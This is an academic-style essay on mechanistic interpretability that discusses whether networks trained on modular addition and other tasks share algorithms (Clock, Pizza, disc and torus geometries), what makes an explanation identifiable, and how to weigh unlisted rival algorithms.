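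One could measure how far apart two programs are instead of asking whether they are the same algorithm. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, considers rules that can rewrite any program without changing what it computes. Two programs are far apart if every chain of rules from one to the other includes a rule that takes a long description. Deleting a comment, for example, takes only a short rule. But Doubrovinski proves that for functions with infinitely many inputs, no program can estimate these distances even roughly, so the definition is of little practical use for comparing algorithms.

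Fixing the level of description in advance is more practical for a catalog. Blass and colleagues discuss two programs that reach the same result, one by looking up 7 stored values and the other by looking up 63. They count the two as one algorithm if the description records only the state before and after the whole step. Anyone who wants to distinguish the programs by their lookups has to include the lookups in the description.

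### One template for Clock and Pizza

McCracken and colleagues describe Clock and Pizza at a higher level and regard them as two ways to carry out one template, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. They compare this to breadth-first search, which explores a graph by visiting all of a point's neighbors before moving further out. Programs can store the list of points in different ways and still carry out the same search.

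The exact theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers that have no common factor, such as 91 = 7 × 13. Suppose a sum modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each of these sets is a coset, and the sum is 10, the only number in both.

A prime modulus such as 59 has no such cosets, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on a network's circle. At frequency 5 on the 12-hour clock, each hour covers 150 degrees, so the order around the circle begins 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1. A neuron whose wave peaks at 0 gives 5 and 7 a value of 0.87, 10 and 2 a value of 0.5, and 3 and 9 a value of zero. The five numbers with positive values (0, 2, 5, 7 and 10) form an approximate coset, whereas the members of an exact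 coset would all have the same value.

In the template, the network uses a modest number of frequencies. For each frequency, it has neurons that each respond when the sum lies in a particular approximate coset. The network then adds up the neurons' outputs, and the correct answer gets the highest total because it is the only number that scores well at every frequency.

How many frequencies does this take? McCracken and colleagues model the logits as the sum of m Clock logits with equal weight and randomly chosen frequencies, so the right answer scores m. They then estimate how large m must be for the right answer to lead every other answer by more than a fraction δ of its score, with probability at least ρ. For modulus n, the condition is

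m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right side is 11.37/2.45, or 4.65, so five frequencies are enough. The right answer then scores 5, and with a probability of at least 90% no other answer scores 4.5 or more. The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, so a modulus of 4,999 needs only nine.

The derivation is heuristic, not a strict proof. For example, it approximates the cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near the peak. For modulus 59, the result seems conservative, since an earlier expression in the derivation gives four frequencies a 94% chance. Networks can also work with fewer frequencies and a smaller lead, as Zhong and colleagues' Model A does with three main circles.

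McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in networks trained on moduli up to 4,999 and found that a logarithmic curve fits the counts closely. They could not explain why one-layer networks that receive each number directly, without a trained embedding, are an exception. These networks learn every possible frequency, as Gromov's did, but with an embedding or another layer they learn only a few.

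They also tested the assumption that neurons compute waves by replacing the neurons in networks of one to four layers with fitted waves. The networks still got every sum right over a wide range of training settings. In transformers, fitting neurons beyond the first layer required waves in a + b as well as separate waves in a and b.

Many networks failed Zhong and colleagues' test for circles. McCracken and colleagues trained similar networks and compared plots of the embeddings with the neurons' frequencies. Whenever a plot was not a circle, its two axes came from different frequencies. If that holds for most of the networks that failed the test, the catalog doesn't need new entries for their embeddings.

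### How much the template excludes

A template that fitted every possible network would explain nothing about trained ones, and part of the evidence for this template is nearly automatic. According to a central theorem, neurons respond on approximate cosets, but McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this is true of any neuron whose weights form a wave. Their definition also allows an approximate coset to be almost any size, and even to include every number. The theorem therefore adds little to the finding that neurons compute waves.

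The template as a whole still excludes some accurate networks. Neither algorithm A, the stored table, nor algorithm B, which subtracts 12, uses waves or combines votes from several frequencies. So the claim that trained networks follow the template could have been false, and the replacement experiments are good evidence that it is true.

The template is less clearly an algorithm. It does not specify how the neurons work out which approximate coset contains the sum, which is the step where Clock and Pizza differ. A catalog entry has to state what the neurons compute from the encoded numbers, and by that standard the template describes a family of entries. In retrospect, McCracken and colleagues place it at the top of Marr's three levels, one above the level of algorithms.

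McCracken and colleagues attribute some of the earlier disagreement to different uses of the word "algorithm". They use it for the whole network's strategy, while Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues used it for what a network does at one frequency. Both accounts can be right, because two networks can share a strategy for combining frequencies but differ in what they do at each one.

McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets. For permutations, they rely on Stander and colleagues' coset account, which doesn't describe how the neurons work together. So for now, the structure shared between networks trained on addition and on permutations is a similarity between individual neurons.

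### Discs, tori and the Clock

Under the template, Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one strategy. In a December 2025 paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, go further and argue that trained networks don't use Clock at all, and that the networks known by that name work like Pizza networks.

The argument starts from what the paper calls a simple neuron. Before ReLU, such a neuron computes

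total(a, b) = cos(wa + r) + cos(wb + s)

where w is the angle between one number and the next, and r and s are the neuron's phases for the two inputs. A theorem then describes what a group of simple neurons with the same frequency can represent.

If each neuron has equal phases, so that r = s, its total can be written as

cos r × (cos wa + cos wb) − sin r × (sin wa + sin wb)

All the neurons in the group then depend on only two quantities, the coordinates of the sum of two points on a circle. This sum is twice the average in step 2 of Pizza, and its values for all pairs of numbers fill a disc. If the phases vary independently, the neurons depend on four quantities, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These give each number's position on its own circle, and the pairs of positions form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

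The torus keeps information that the disc loses. All pairs of opposite numbers land at the center of the disc, whatever their sums, but they have separate positions on the torus. Adding the torus's coordinates in pairs gives the disc, but a point at the disc's center isn't enough to recover the position on the torus.

Clock fits neither case. In the version Zhong and colleagues described, attention finishes adding the angles, so the neurons would receive cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that Clock is "theoretically plausible" but "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, Clock drops from the highest grade of possibility (some trained network is known to use it) to the lowest (some set of weights would implement it).

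### The evidence from phases and from Zhong's networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested whether real networks have equal phases by training four network designs with modulus 59 and recording which pair of numbers (a, b) each neuron responds to most strongly. A neuron with equal phases responds most strongly to a pair with a = b.

| Design | How it combines the two embeddings | Where neurons peak | Usual shape in the first layer |
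|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Add | adds them | at a = b | disc |
| Constant attention | takes equal shares | mostly near a = b | disc |
| Ordinary attention | takes shares that depend on a and b | mostly near a = b | disc |
| MLP-Concat | joins them end to end | widely spread | torus |

The paper's results section describes 703 networks drawn from the four designs, but two appendices give 703 for each design, or 2,812 in all. The larger figure is probably right, since the appendices are more specific and the main text elsewhere refers to thousands of trained networks.

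The shapes in the last column come from a separate analysis of 100 seeds per design and depth, which used a program to count the holes in a cloud of points. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops around an enclosed space. By this count, both attention designs mostly have discs in the first layer and circles or discs in later layers.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded Model A and Model B, which Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of Pizza and Clock. They examined the neurons for one frequency in each network. In both, two directions account for more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' totals.

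An exact Clock also needs only two directions, so that number alone would not rule it out. But its points would lie on a circle, while Model B's fill a disc that looks almost the same as Model A's. Model B's neurons also respond most strongly when a and b are close together, a dependence on distance that Zhong and colleagues had treated as the mark of Pizza. This is strong evidence that attention does not finish adding the angles at that frequency in Model B.

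### What the conclusion assumes

The theorem excludes Clock almost by definition. A simple neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, while Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it requires a wave in a + b at the same stage. The case against Clock therefore depends on measurements showing that neurons are simple. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report in an appendix that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention contain a wave in a + b, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak multiplier.

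The analysis also applies to the neurons' totals before ReLU, but in Nanda and colleagues' original account, the neurons themselves do part of the multiplication. Under that account, the sum of angles should appear only after ReLU for three of the five frequencies in their main run. Finding a disc or torus before ReLU does not rule this out.

The torus solution makes this point clearer, because a network must apply the identities in step 2 of Clock to get from a torus to the right answer. The neurons in MLP-Concat networks respond almost equally at all distances between a and b, as expected from Clock. An MLP-Concat network could therefore count as a Clock in which the neurons do the multiplying. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues list the torus as a previously unidentified solution, which is true of its shape, but the calculation that follows it was already known.

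The theorem also has only two cases, perfectly equal phases and everything else. The attention networks fall in between: most of their neurons peak near a = b but not exactly there, so "disc" is a good approximation for them.

### What the older measurements still separate

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell Clock from Pizza. Gradient symmetricity compares how the output responds to changes in the two embeddings, and distance irrelevance measures whether the right answer's logit depends on how far apart the two input numbers are. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed both. For gradient symmetricity, they used every combination of a, b and c instead of a random sample of 100.

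They then used a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy to compare the designs. It is zero when two groups of networks have the same distribution of results and grows as the distributions become more different. Numbers in the table below can be compared only within a column.

| Designs compared | Where neurons peak | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
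| Constant attention and MLP-Add | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary attention and MLP-Add | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Constant attention and MLP-Concat | 0.20 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Ordinary attention and MLP-Concat | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.10 |

The two attention designs are the closest pair in every column, but in gradient symmetricity they are not much closer to each other than ordinary attention is to MLP-Add. The appendix describes them as "very close to each other under all metrics", while its table labels their difference in gradient symmetricity "very strong". The two groups of networks overlap, so neither measurement classifies every network correctly, but the groups are still distinguishable.

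The MLP-Add results are more awkward for the paper. Its main text groups both attention designs with MLP-Add because all three have discs. But in a note to an appendix table, the paper draws the opposite conclusion from the large distances in the last two columns: the attention networks "are not performing vector addition".

The two findings may be compatible, since the disc describes the neurons' totals at one stage, whereas gradient symmetricity depends on the whole path from the embeddings to the logits. With ordinary attention, changing a's embedding also changes how much of b's embedding gets through. Two networks could therefore have the same shape at one stage and still respond differently to changes in their inputs.

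The paper makes a good case that Model B is not a Clock in Zhong and colleagues' sense, and that such Clocks are rare under the training settings it used. But it does not show that constant and ordinary attention lead to the same algorithm in every respect. For modulus 59, it seems more accurate to describe networks with the two kinds of attention as two overlapping groups within one family.

### Comparing networks without naming their algorithms

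Both papers merge catalog entries by describing what the networks do. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to test whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what it is. They treat two algorithms as the same if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all the networks that implement an algorithm, so the test samples them by altering parts of each of the two networks that don't matter for the task. It then checks whether a network's internal activity is closer to its own variant's or to the other network's. Two networks are close if a linear map can turn each one's activity into the other's with little error. If the two networks share an algorithm, a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variant is always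 closer, the score is 0.

To check the test on known algorithms, Sun and Toneva designed six solutions by hand for the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check the result in different ways, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, one by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list.

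Each solution had 100 networks, with two to six layers and widely varying widths, trained to keep the same algorithm. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same solution had high scores. Pairs with different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a duplicate-finding network averaged 0.01. The scores support a catalog of either six entries, one for each solution, or two, one for sorting and one for duplicate-finding.

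They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that models within each family use similar components for this task, but that the families differ. The scores fit this pattern, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This is weaker evidence than the hand-built networks provide, because models in a family also share training data and other design choices, which could make their activity similar whatever algorithm they use.

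Sun and Toneva also prove that a test of this kind needs a fixed level of description. Any two networks with the same outputs share a description with a single step from input to output. If sharing any description were enough, every network that gets all the sums right would count as using the same algorithm.

Whether two algorithms count as one also depends on the choice of distance. Theirs requires a linear map in both directions, and a linear map can turn a torus into a disc, but none can turn the disc back into the torus. At that stage their distance would therefore separate the two shapes, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put them in a single class because the disc is a projection of the torus.

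### When the method creates the difference

Two descriptions can also differ because of how researchers obtained them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied this in five Pythia models. The models' task was to copy a word that had followed the same five words earlier in the text. The researchers used an automated search that removes connections from a model as long as its output hardly changes. The remaining connections form a circuit, which can do most of the task without the others.

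They ran the search separately on rare words, common words, two groups in between and a mixture, with three fresh samples of each, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for different groups contained different connections, which might suggest that the models copy rare and common words in different ways.

But a circuit found with one group of words generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on the same group of words found different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search returns one of many interchangeable sets of connections.

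A test might find no difference because it cannot detect one, so they also trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying after one cue and recalling a memorized answer after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different parts of the model, and the test detected the difference. The test could still miss an accuracy advantage smaller than one to three percentage points, and it did not examine differences between positions in the text or between features within a component.

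This study compares circuits within one trained model, not networks trained from different seeds, so it does not bear directly on Clock and Pizza. But it is a reason to be cautious about counting two entries as different algorithms when only their lists of parts differ. Swapping parts between the circuits, or testing each circuit on the other's inputs, gives better evidence of a real difference than comparing the lists.

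### What a merged entry leaves out

McCracken et al. and Moisescu-Pareja et al. present their results as support for universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar internal solutions. On this view, the merged description is correct, and the older entries describe details of one algorithm as if they were separate algorithms. The template explains things that Clock and Pizza separately do not. It applies to several designs, and it gives a rough number of frequencies for an untried modulus. A more abstract account can be the actual explanation of a general pattern, as Bokulich argued for striped vegetation.

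The case against merging is that networks under the same template can fail differently, in ways the template doesn't predict. When Zhong and colleagues left Model A with a single circle, it failed at particular distances between the two numbers. The disc explains these failures, because pairs of nearly opposite numbers land close to its center. A torus keeps those pairs apart, so there is no reason to expect a network that uses one to fail at the same distances.

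Different questions about the same network therefore need different levels of description:

| Question | Description that answers it |
|---|---|
| Why do a handful of frequencies suffice for modulus 59? | the shared template |
| Which sums become unreliable when only one circle is left? | disc or torus |
| Does attention or the layer of neurons multiply? | where the wave in a + b first appears |
| Why does this run use frequency 17 and not 18? | the starting weights and the training run |

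A catalog can include all of these levels if it lists the template as a family and the discs, tori and Clocks as its members. A practical rule would be to list two members separately when a measurement or intervention relevant to the question should give different results for them. Under this rule, the 75 copying circuits count as one mechanism on present evidence, and the disc and the torus remain two entries.

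Under this rule, a catalog has no single correct length, and any merger is provisional because a new test may reveal a difference that the old ones missed. Wrongly merging two entries is usually worse than keeping a duplicate, because a duplicate leads to some unnecessary testing, while a wrong merger can hide the inputs on which one network fails and the other doesn't.

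## When a catalog entry explains a particular network

Suppose researchers train a third network on the 12-hour clock. Network 3 gets all 144 sums right, and the researchers' catalog has two entries: algorithm A, which stores the table, and algorithm B, which subtracts 12 from totals of 12 or more. They might reason like this:

1. Any network that gets all the sums right uses A or B.
2. Network 3 gets all the sums right.
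3. An experiment rules out B.
4. Therefore, Network 3 uses A.

Philosophers call this eliminative inference. Anyone can check premise 2, and a good experiment can establish premise 3. Premise 1 is the weak one, because it is true only if the catalog is complete. Each entry shows that one method would work, but even a long list of working methods doesn't rule out others. Here the premise is false, since a network could also convert the numbers to angles and add those.

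A network could also combine A and B, either by running A on some sums and B on others or by running both at once and adding their logits. An experiment that rules out pure B would not rule out such a mixture.

### Rivals nobody has thought of

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argues that scientists are often in this position. He holds that elimination is reliable only if scientists can be reasonably sure they have considered "all of the most likely, plausible, or reasonable alternatives" (quoted in Ruhmkorff 2011, *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*). He uses historical cases to argue that they usually can't be. Darwin, for example, thought that parents' features directly cause their offspring's features, and did not consider that hereditary material might cause both.

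Stanford's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the same pattern in mechanics from Aristotle to the present. The evidence for each theory also supported the theory that later replaced it, which nobody had yet conceived. Stanford infers that today's fundamental theories probably have such rivals too, and calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

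Something similar has happened in research on small networks. Nanda and colleagues tested for Clock before anyone had described Pizza, whose logits resemble Clock's. The measurements that Chughtai and colleagues took as evidence for matrix composition also fit coset circuits, which were described later.

One common reply is that an unknown rival explanation is no reason for doubt until someone produces it. As Philip Kitcher put it, "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". Stanford agrees that the bare possibility of a rival is not enough, which is why he argues from past cases. Ruhmkorff objects that those cases are a biased sample. Stanford looked at theories that scientists later replaced, and such theories will nearly always have had a rival that nobody had thought of. Ruhmkorff compares this to estimating how common tigers are when you can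 only record places that have them. The examples from Clock and matrix composition have the same bias, since I could only pick accounts that later work had challenged.

This kind of bias weakens the inference that every current account has an undiscovered alternative, but it is not evidence that the catalog is complete.

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber reply that individual scientists may overlook alternatives that a large community finds over time. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, turns this idea into a formula. Let a be the probability that a theory has no serious rival, before anyone has searched for one. Let s be the probability that the search would have found a rival if there were one. If the search finds nothing, then

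probability of no rival = 1 / (1 + (1 − s) × (1/a − 1))

In Dellsén's example, a is 0.2 and s is 0.9, which gives 0.71. A thorough search can therefore justify some confidence even if a rival seemed likely at first. With the same a and a poor search, say s = 0.3, the result is 0.26.

Dellsén lists four things that affect s: how hard it is to think of theories in the field, how willing scientists are to consider new ones, how many capable people are looking, and how long they have looked. The search for modular-addition algorithms has been modest by these standards. A few teams did most of the work, mainly since 2023, and an algorithm that training produces may be unlike anything a person would write. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) points out that data that support a theory would also support an unconceived alternative, so success in fitting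 a known entry can't make up for a poor search.

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, accepts that scientists fail to think of good alternatives, but denies that this undermines everything they believe. Physicists' theories of the electron changed greatly, but they all included negative charge, which experimenters could use to manipulate things systematically. Chakravartty thinks detailed causal knowledge like this is likely to survive a change of theory.

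A researcher can be confident about part of an entry while leaving the rest open. In the modular-addition research, for example, deletion experiments showed that the networks in Nanda and colleagues' five runs depend on a few frequencies. Researchers don't dispute that finding, but they still disagree about how the networks combine a and b.

### Reserving weight for unlisted algorithms

A hypothetical test shows how much an incomplete catalog matters. Network 3 passes if deleting any single neuron causes errors in at most two of the 144 sums. A network that runs algorithm A should nearly always pass, because each neuron handles one pair of numbers. A network that runs B will usually fail, because its neurons take part in many sums, but it could pass if training has spread each step over many neurons. A network that runs an algorithm missing from the catalog might pass or fail.

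Suppose the chances of passing are 0.95 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.50 for anything unlisted. To update on a pass, multiply each starting probability by the chance of passing, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1. The table compares a small reserve for unlisted algorithms with a large one:

| | Chance of passing | Small reserve: before | After | Large reserve: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
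| A | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Unlisted | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Someone who assumed the catalog was complete and started with 0.5 each for A and B would end at 0.90 for A. The same result can give A a probability of 0.90, 0.82 or 0.55, depending only on how much probability was reserved for unlisted algorithms. B becomes very unlikely in every case, so the experiment separates A from B. It does little to rule out unlisted algorithms, because A is only 1.9 times as likely as they are to pass.

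More tests help if they are independent and unlisted algorithms often fail them. With the large reserve, passing a second test with the same probabilities would raise the probability of A from 0.55 to 0.72. Passing just one test that unlisted algorithms pass only 5% of the time would put it higher, at 0.85. But if unlisted algorithms passed that test as often as A does, the probability of A would be 0.41, and repeating the test would never distinguish them from A.

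Choosing the reserve is difficult. Philosophers call "anything unlisted" the catch-all hypothesis, a term in the title of Stanford's 2009 paper *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis*. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines the verdicts of several theories about whether AI systems are conscious, discusses adding an unknown theory to the list, but nobody knows what probability to give it or what it would predict. The paper also suggests that its more general entries already cover many theories nobody has thought of. A broad template for modular addition may likewise cover unlisted algorithms, but it would be less informative about any one network.

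Unlike historians of science, network researchers can train more networks. If they trained 20 networks with Network 3's procedure, each from a different random seed, and found that all 20 used A or B, they could be 95% confident that at most 14% of such networks use anything else. This works only if they examine each network closely enough to recognize a third algorithm. Existing surveys suggest that a reserve of 0.40 can be reasonable. About two-thirds of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks failed their test for circles, and 45% of Wu and colleagues' permutation networks departed from the best available account. Some of those networks may use a variant of a known entry, so these figures are not direct estimates of the reserve.

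### Many explanations can pass the accepted tests

Even with a complete list, the tests might not single out one explanation. When they do, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call the explanation identifiable. Their paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checks for this property in networks small enough for a computer to go through the candidates one by one. The first example is a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. It learned XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1.

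An explanation of this network consists of a set of logic gates and the neurons that carry them out. Several sets of gates compute XOR. One checks that "a or b" is true and "a and b" is false. Another checks whether "a but not b" or "b but not a" is true.

One of the two ways researchers look for such explanations is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. To imitate this approach, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the network by itself and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate that matched its activity. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

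Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. To test for it, they change an intermediate value in the algorithm to what it would be for another input, make the corresponding change to the neurons, and check whether the two outputs agree. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms this way. Both passed perfectly, for a total of 159 matches when each place they fit is counted separately.

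The team repeated the experiment with different seeds, logic gates and layer sizes:

| | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of explanations, 2 neurons per layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median number of explanations, 5 neurons per layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |
| Networks with exactly one explanation | none | under 2% |

These figures leave out networks in which the search found no explanation. The circuit-first counts are also too low, because in these runs the team examined only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network's components. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but more than one remained. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

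The totals overstate the problem for catalogs. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, whereas a catalog would list that algorithm once. XOR also has only four input pairs, compared with 12,769 for addition modulo 113, so there are few inputs on which a wrong interpretation of a neuron could fail. And the full network may not rely on a circuit that computes XOR when run alone.

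Two different algorithms passed the intervention test perfectly, which is the most important result for catalogs. If researchers had tested only one, they would have seen a perfect score and no sign of the other. A high score is therefore evidence for an entry only to the extent that competing algorithms would score lower.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation can be useful without being unique, since people may only need it to predict or control what a network does. Their example is a dispute over a method that searches a network for a proposed algorithm. Critics warned that the method's interventions can activate pathways that are normally dormant, which would misrepresent how the network works. Defenders answered, in part, that people can still use the explanations to predict and manipulate the network.

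This is a good reply if the competing explanations agree about every case that matters to the user. Someone who only wants the answers to the 144 sums can use either A or B, regardless of which one Network 3 runs. But A and B disagree about what happens after a neuron is deleted, so someone who plans to delete neurons needs to know which is right. Explanations that agree on the tested inputs may also disagree on others.

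Being able to predict Network 3's answers with A is useful, but it does not establish that the network uses A, a claim that belongs to the highest grade of possibility. When two entries pass the same tests, they may describe one algorithm at different levels, in which case both can be true. The network may also contain both algorithms, as a redundant network could. Or the tests may be too weak to show that one entry is false. Accepting both entries is reasonable in the first two cases, but in the third it leaves open which entry is false.

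### Ten training runs of one language model

A researcher who has explained one network may want to apply the explanation to a network trained from another seed. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied modular addition) provides evidence about how well this works. It compares ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model with 144 attention heads. The runs differ only in the random seeds that set the initial weights and the order of the training data.

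One of their tasks is the kind of sentence completion that Sun and Toneva used. For example, Mary and John go to a store, and John gives a drink to someone the model must name. The right answer is the name that occurs only once, here "Mary". Each sentence has a partner that repeats Mary's name instead, so the right answer is "John". The team ran the model on the first sentence but replaced the outputs of some heads at the last word with their outputs from the partner sentence. If the model then preferred "John", those heads had carried the answer.

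They called a set of heads sufficient if this worked on more than 90% of 1,000 sentence pairs, and looked for the smallest sufficient set in each run. All ten runs were 91% to 99% accurate on the task, but the sets differed in size:

| Heads in the smallest sufficient set found | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |

These sizes are exact for nine of the runs, because the team tried each head alone and every pair. In the remaining run no pair was enough, but the search may have missed a sufficient set of three or four heads.

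The 90% threshold exaggerates some of the differences. A pair of heads counts as sufficient if it succeeds 91% of the time but not 89%, even though the two runs may be nearly alike. But the threshold can't explain the extremes. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of the pairs in one run and only 23.6% in another.

The heads also changed within a run. In the run the team followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Over the same period, the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the size of the smallest set of heads found changed twelve times between checkpoints.

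So an explanation based on particular heads, or on one head being enough, does not carry over from one seed to another, or even to a later checkpoint of the same run. Two networks can be equally accurate when the explanation holds for only one of them.

The runs may still use the same algorithm. The experiment identifies heads that are sufficient to switch the answer, but not what those heads compute. Three heads in one run could share a job that a single head does in another, in which case the runs would differ only in where the computation happens. Alternatively, one run could raise the score of the right name while another lowers the score of the repeated name, in which case the algorithms would differ. Replacing the heads' outputs could switch the answer in either case.

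Other evidence favors a shared algorithm, though it comes from different comparisons. Sun and Toneva found high similarity scores among Pythia models on this kind of task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components changed. Whether the ten runs share an algorithm remains open. An explanation of the network from one seed is a good hypothesis about the network from another. Its algorithm is more likely to carry over than its list of heads, but both need testing again.

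### From relevance to role

The Pythia experiment illustrates a distinction that Hu and colleagues consider essential, between a component's causal relevance and its causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it affects the network's behavior, and its causal role is the operation it performs. Many experiments on networks show that a component is relevant, but a catalog entry is a claim about its role.

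Relevance can be misleading because the rest of the system also reacts to an intervention. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, in which temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts song at once, but birds soon recover their song after the region is permanently destroyed. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits, so the immediate effect does not show that the region itself produces the song. In language models, the opposite error can occur because later parts of the model sometimes compensate after researchers remove an attention head, making the head seem less important than it was.

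To identify a role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation and working out what should change, where and when, and what should stay the same. Deleting a circle from a Clock or Pizza network shows only that the circle is relevant, since both algorithms need it. A better experiment is to move *a* around the circle while keeping *b* fixed. Under both algorithms, the direction of the resulting point should turn with the sum. Its distance from the center should stay the same under Clock, but shrink under Pizza as *a* approaches the position opposite *b*.

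An explanation also has to show how a network's parts work together. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on the part of a mouse's brain that prepares movements, which has a copy in each hemisphere. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to its normal pattern, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the end of the waiting period. It took both results to show that the two sides can restore each other. The same design could reveal a network that contains two algorithms, because deleting either one might do little harm, but deleting both would ruin the network's performance.

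### Conditions for accepting an entry

These arguments suggest five conditions for accepting an entry as the how-actually explanation of a target network. None of the sources proposes all five together, and the support for them varies:

| Condition | Support |
|---|---|
| The target network shows the signatures that the entry predicts | Craver's account of mechanisms and Hu and colleagues support this directly |
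| Tests separate the entry from each live rival and from mixtures | Méloux and colleagues show why rivals matter; the part about mixtures is an inference from networks that look like hybrids |
| The part of the network's behavior that the entry leaves unexplained has a known limit over stated inputs | Compact proofs show that this is possible; making it a condition is an inference |
| Some probability remains for unlisted algorithms | Stanford and Dellsén support this for scientific theories; applying it to networks is an inference |
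| The claim states its level of description | Hu and colleagues, Blass and colleagues, and Sun and Toneva all support this |

A live rival is an algorithm that the network's design allows and earlier tests have not ruled out. He, Wu and colleagues explain mathematically when experiments can separate a claim from its rivals. Let D be the average evidence that one trial provides, under the best mix of experiments, against the most similar network for which the claim would be false. Establishing the claim with an error rate of α takes at least ln(1/α)/D trials on average, and no number of trials is enough if D is zero. With an error rate of 5% and D = 0.01, the minimum average is about 300 trials.

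In one experiment, two small systems had the same outputs, but only one had feedback loops. Recording only inputs and outputs provided no evidence about which system was which, no matter how many trials were run. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

Mixtures need their own tests because an experiment that separates two pure algorithms may not detect a combination of them. Take the 12-hour clock at frequency 1. The overall size of a network's logits can vary, so the table gives the right answer's logit for two sums relative to its logit for 3 + 3:

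| Algorithm | 3 + 6 | 1 + 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza | 0.71 | 0 |
| Half Clock, half Pizza | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Pizza with an accompanying pizza at half weight | 1.41 | 1 |

The sum 1 + 7 separates Clock from Pizza as clearly as possible. But it gives the same result for Clock and Pizza with an accompanying pizza, so a researcher who tested only that sum could put the network under the wrong entry. Testing 3 + 6 as well separates all four. Since mixtures can occur in any proportion, estimating the proportion is better than testing for one particular mixture.

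The third condition requires a limit because averages can hide exceptions. Suppose a network runs algorithm B, but one extra neuron changes its answers to 8 + 9 and 9 + 8. B still predicts 142 of the 144 answers, or 98.6%, so most summary measures would look excellent even though the account is wrong about those two sums. For small networks, a compact proof or a check of every input can set a strict limit on such exceptions. Language models have too many possible prompts for this, so the limit has to be statistical and apply to a stated range of prompts. In seven larger language models, He, Wu and colleagues set such limits for claims about which heads are sufficient, and certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested.

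Many published claims about whole algorithms don't meet these strict conditions, but a researcher can often accept a narrower claim. For example, Nanda and colleagues' main run provides much better evidence that the network computes with sums of angles than that it uses Clock rather than a rival algorithm.

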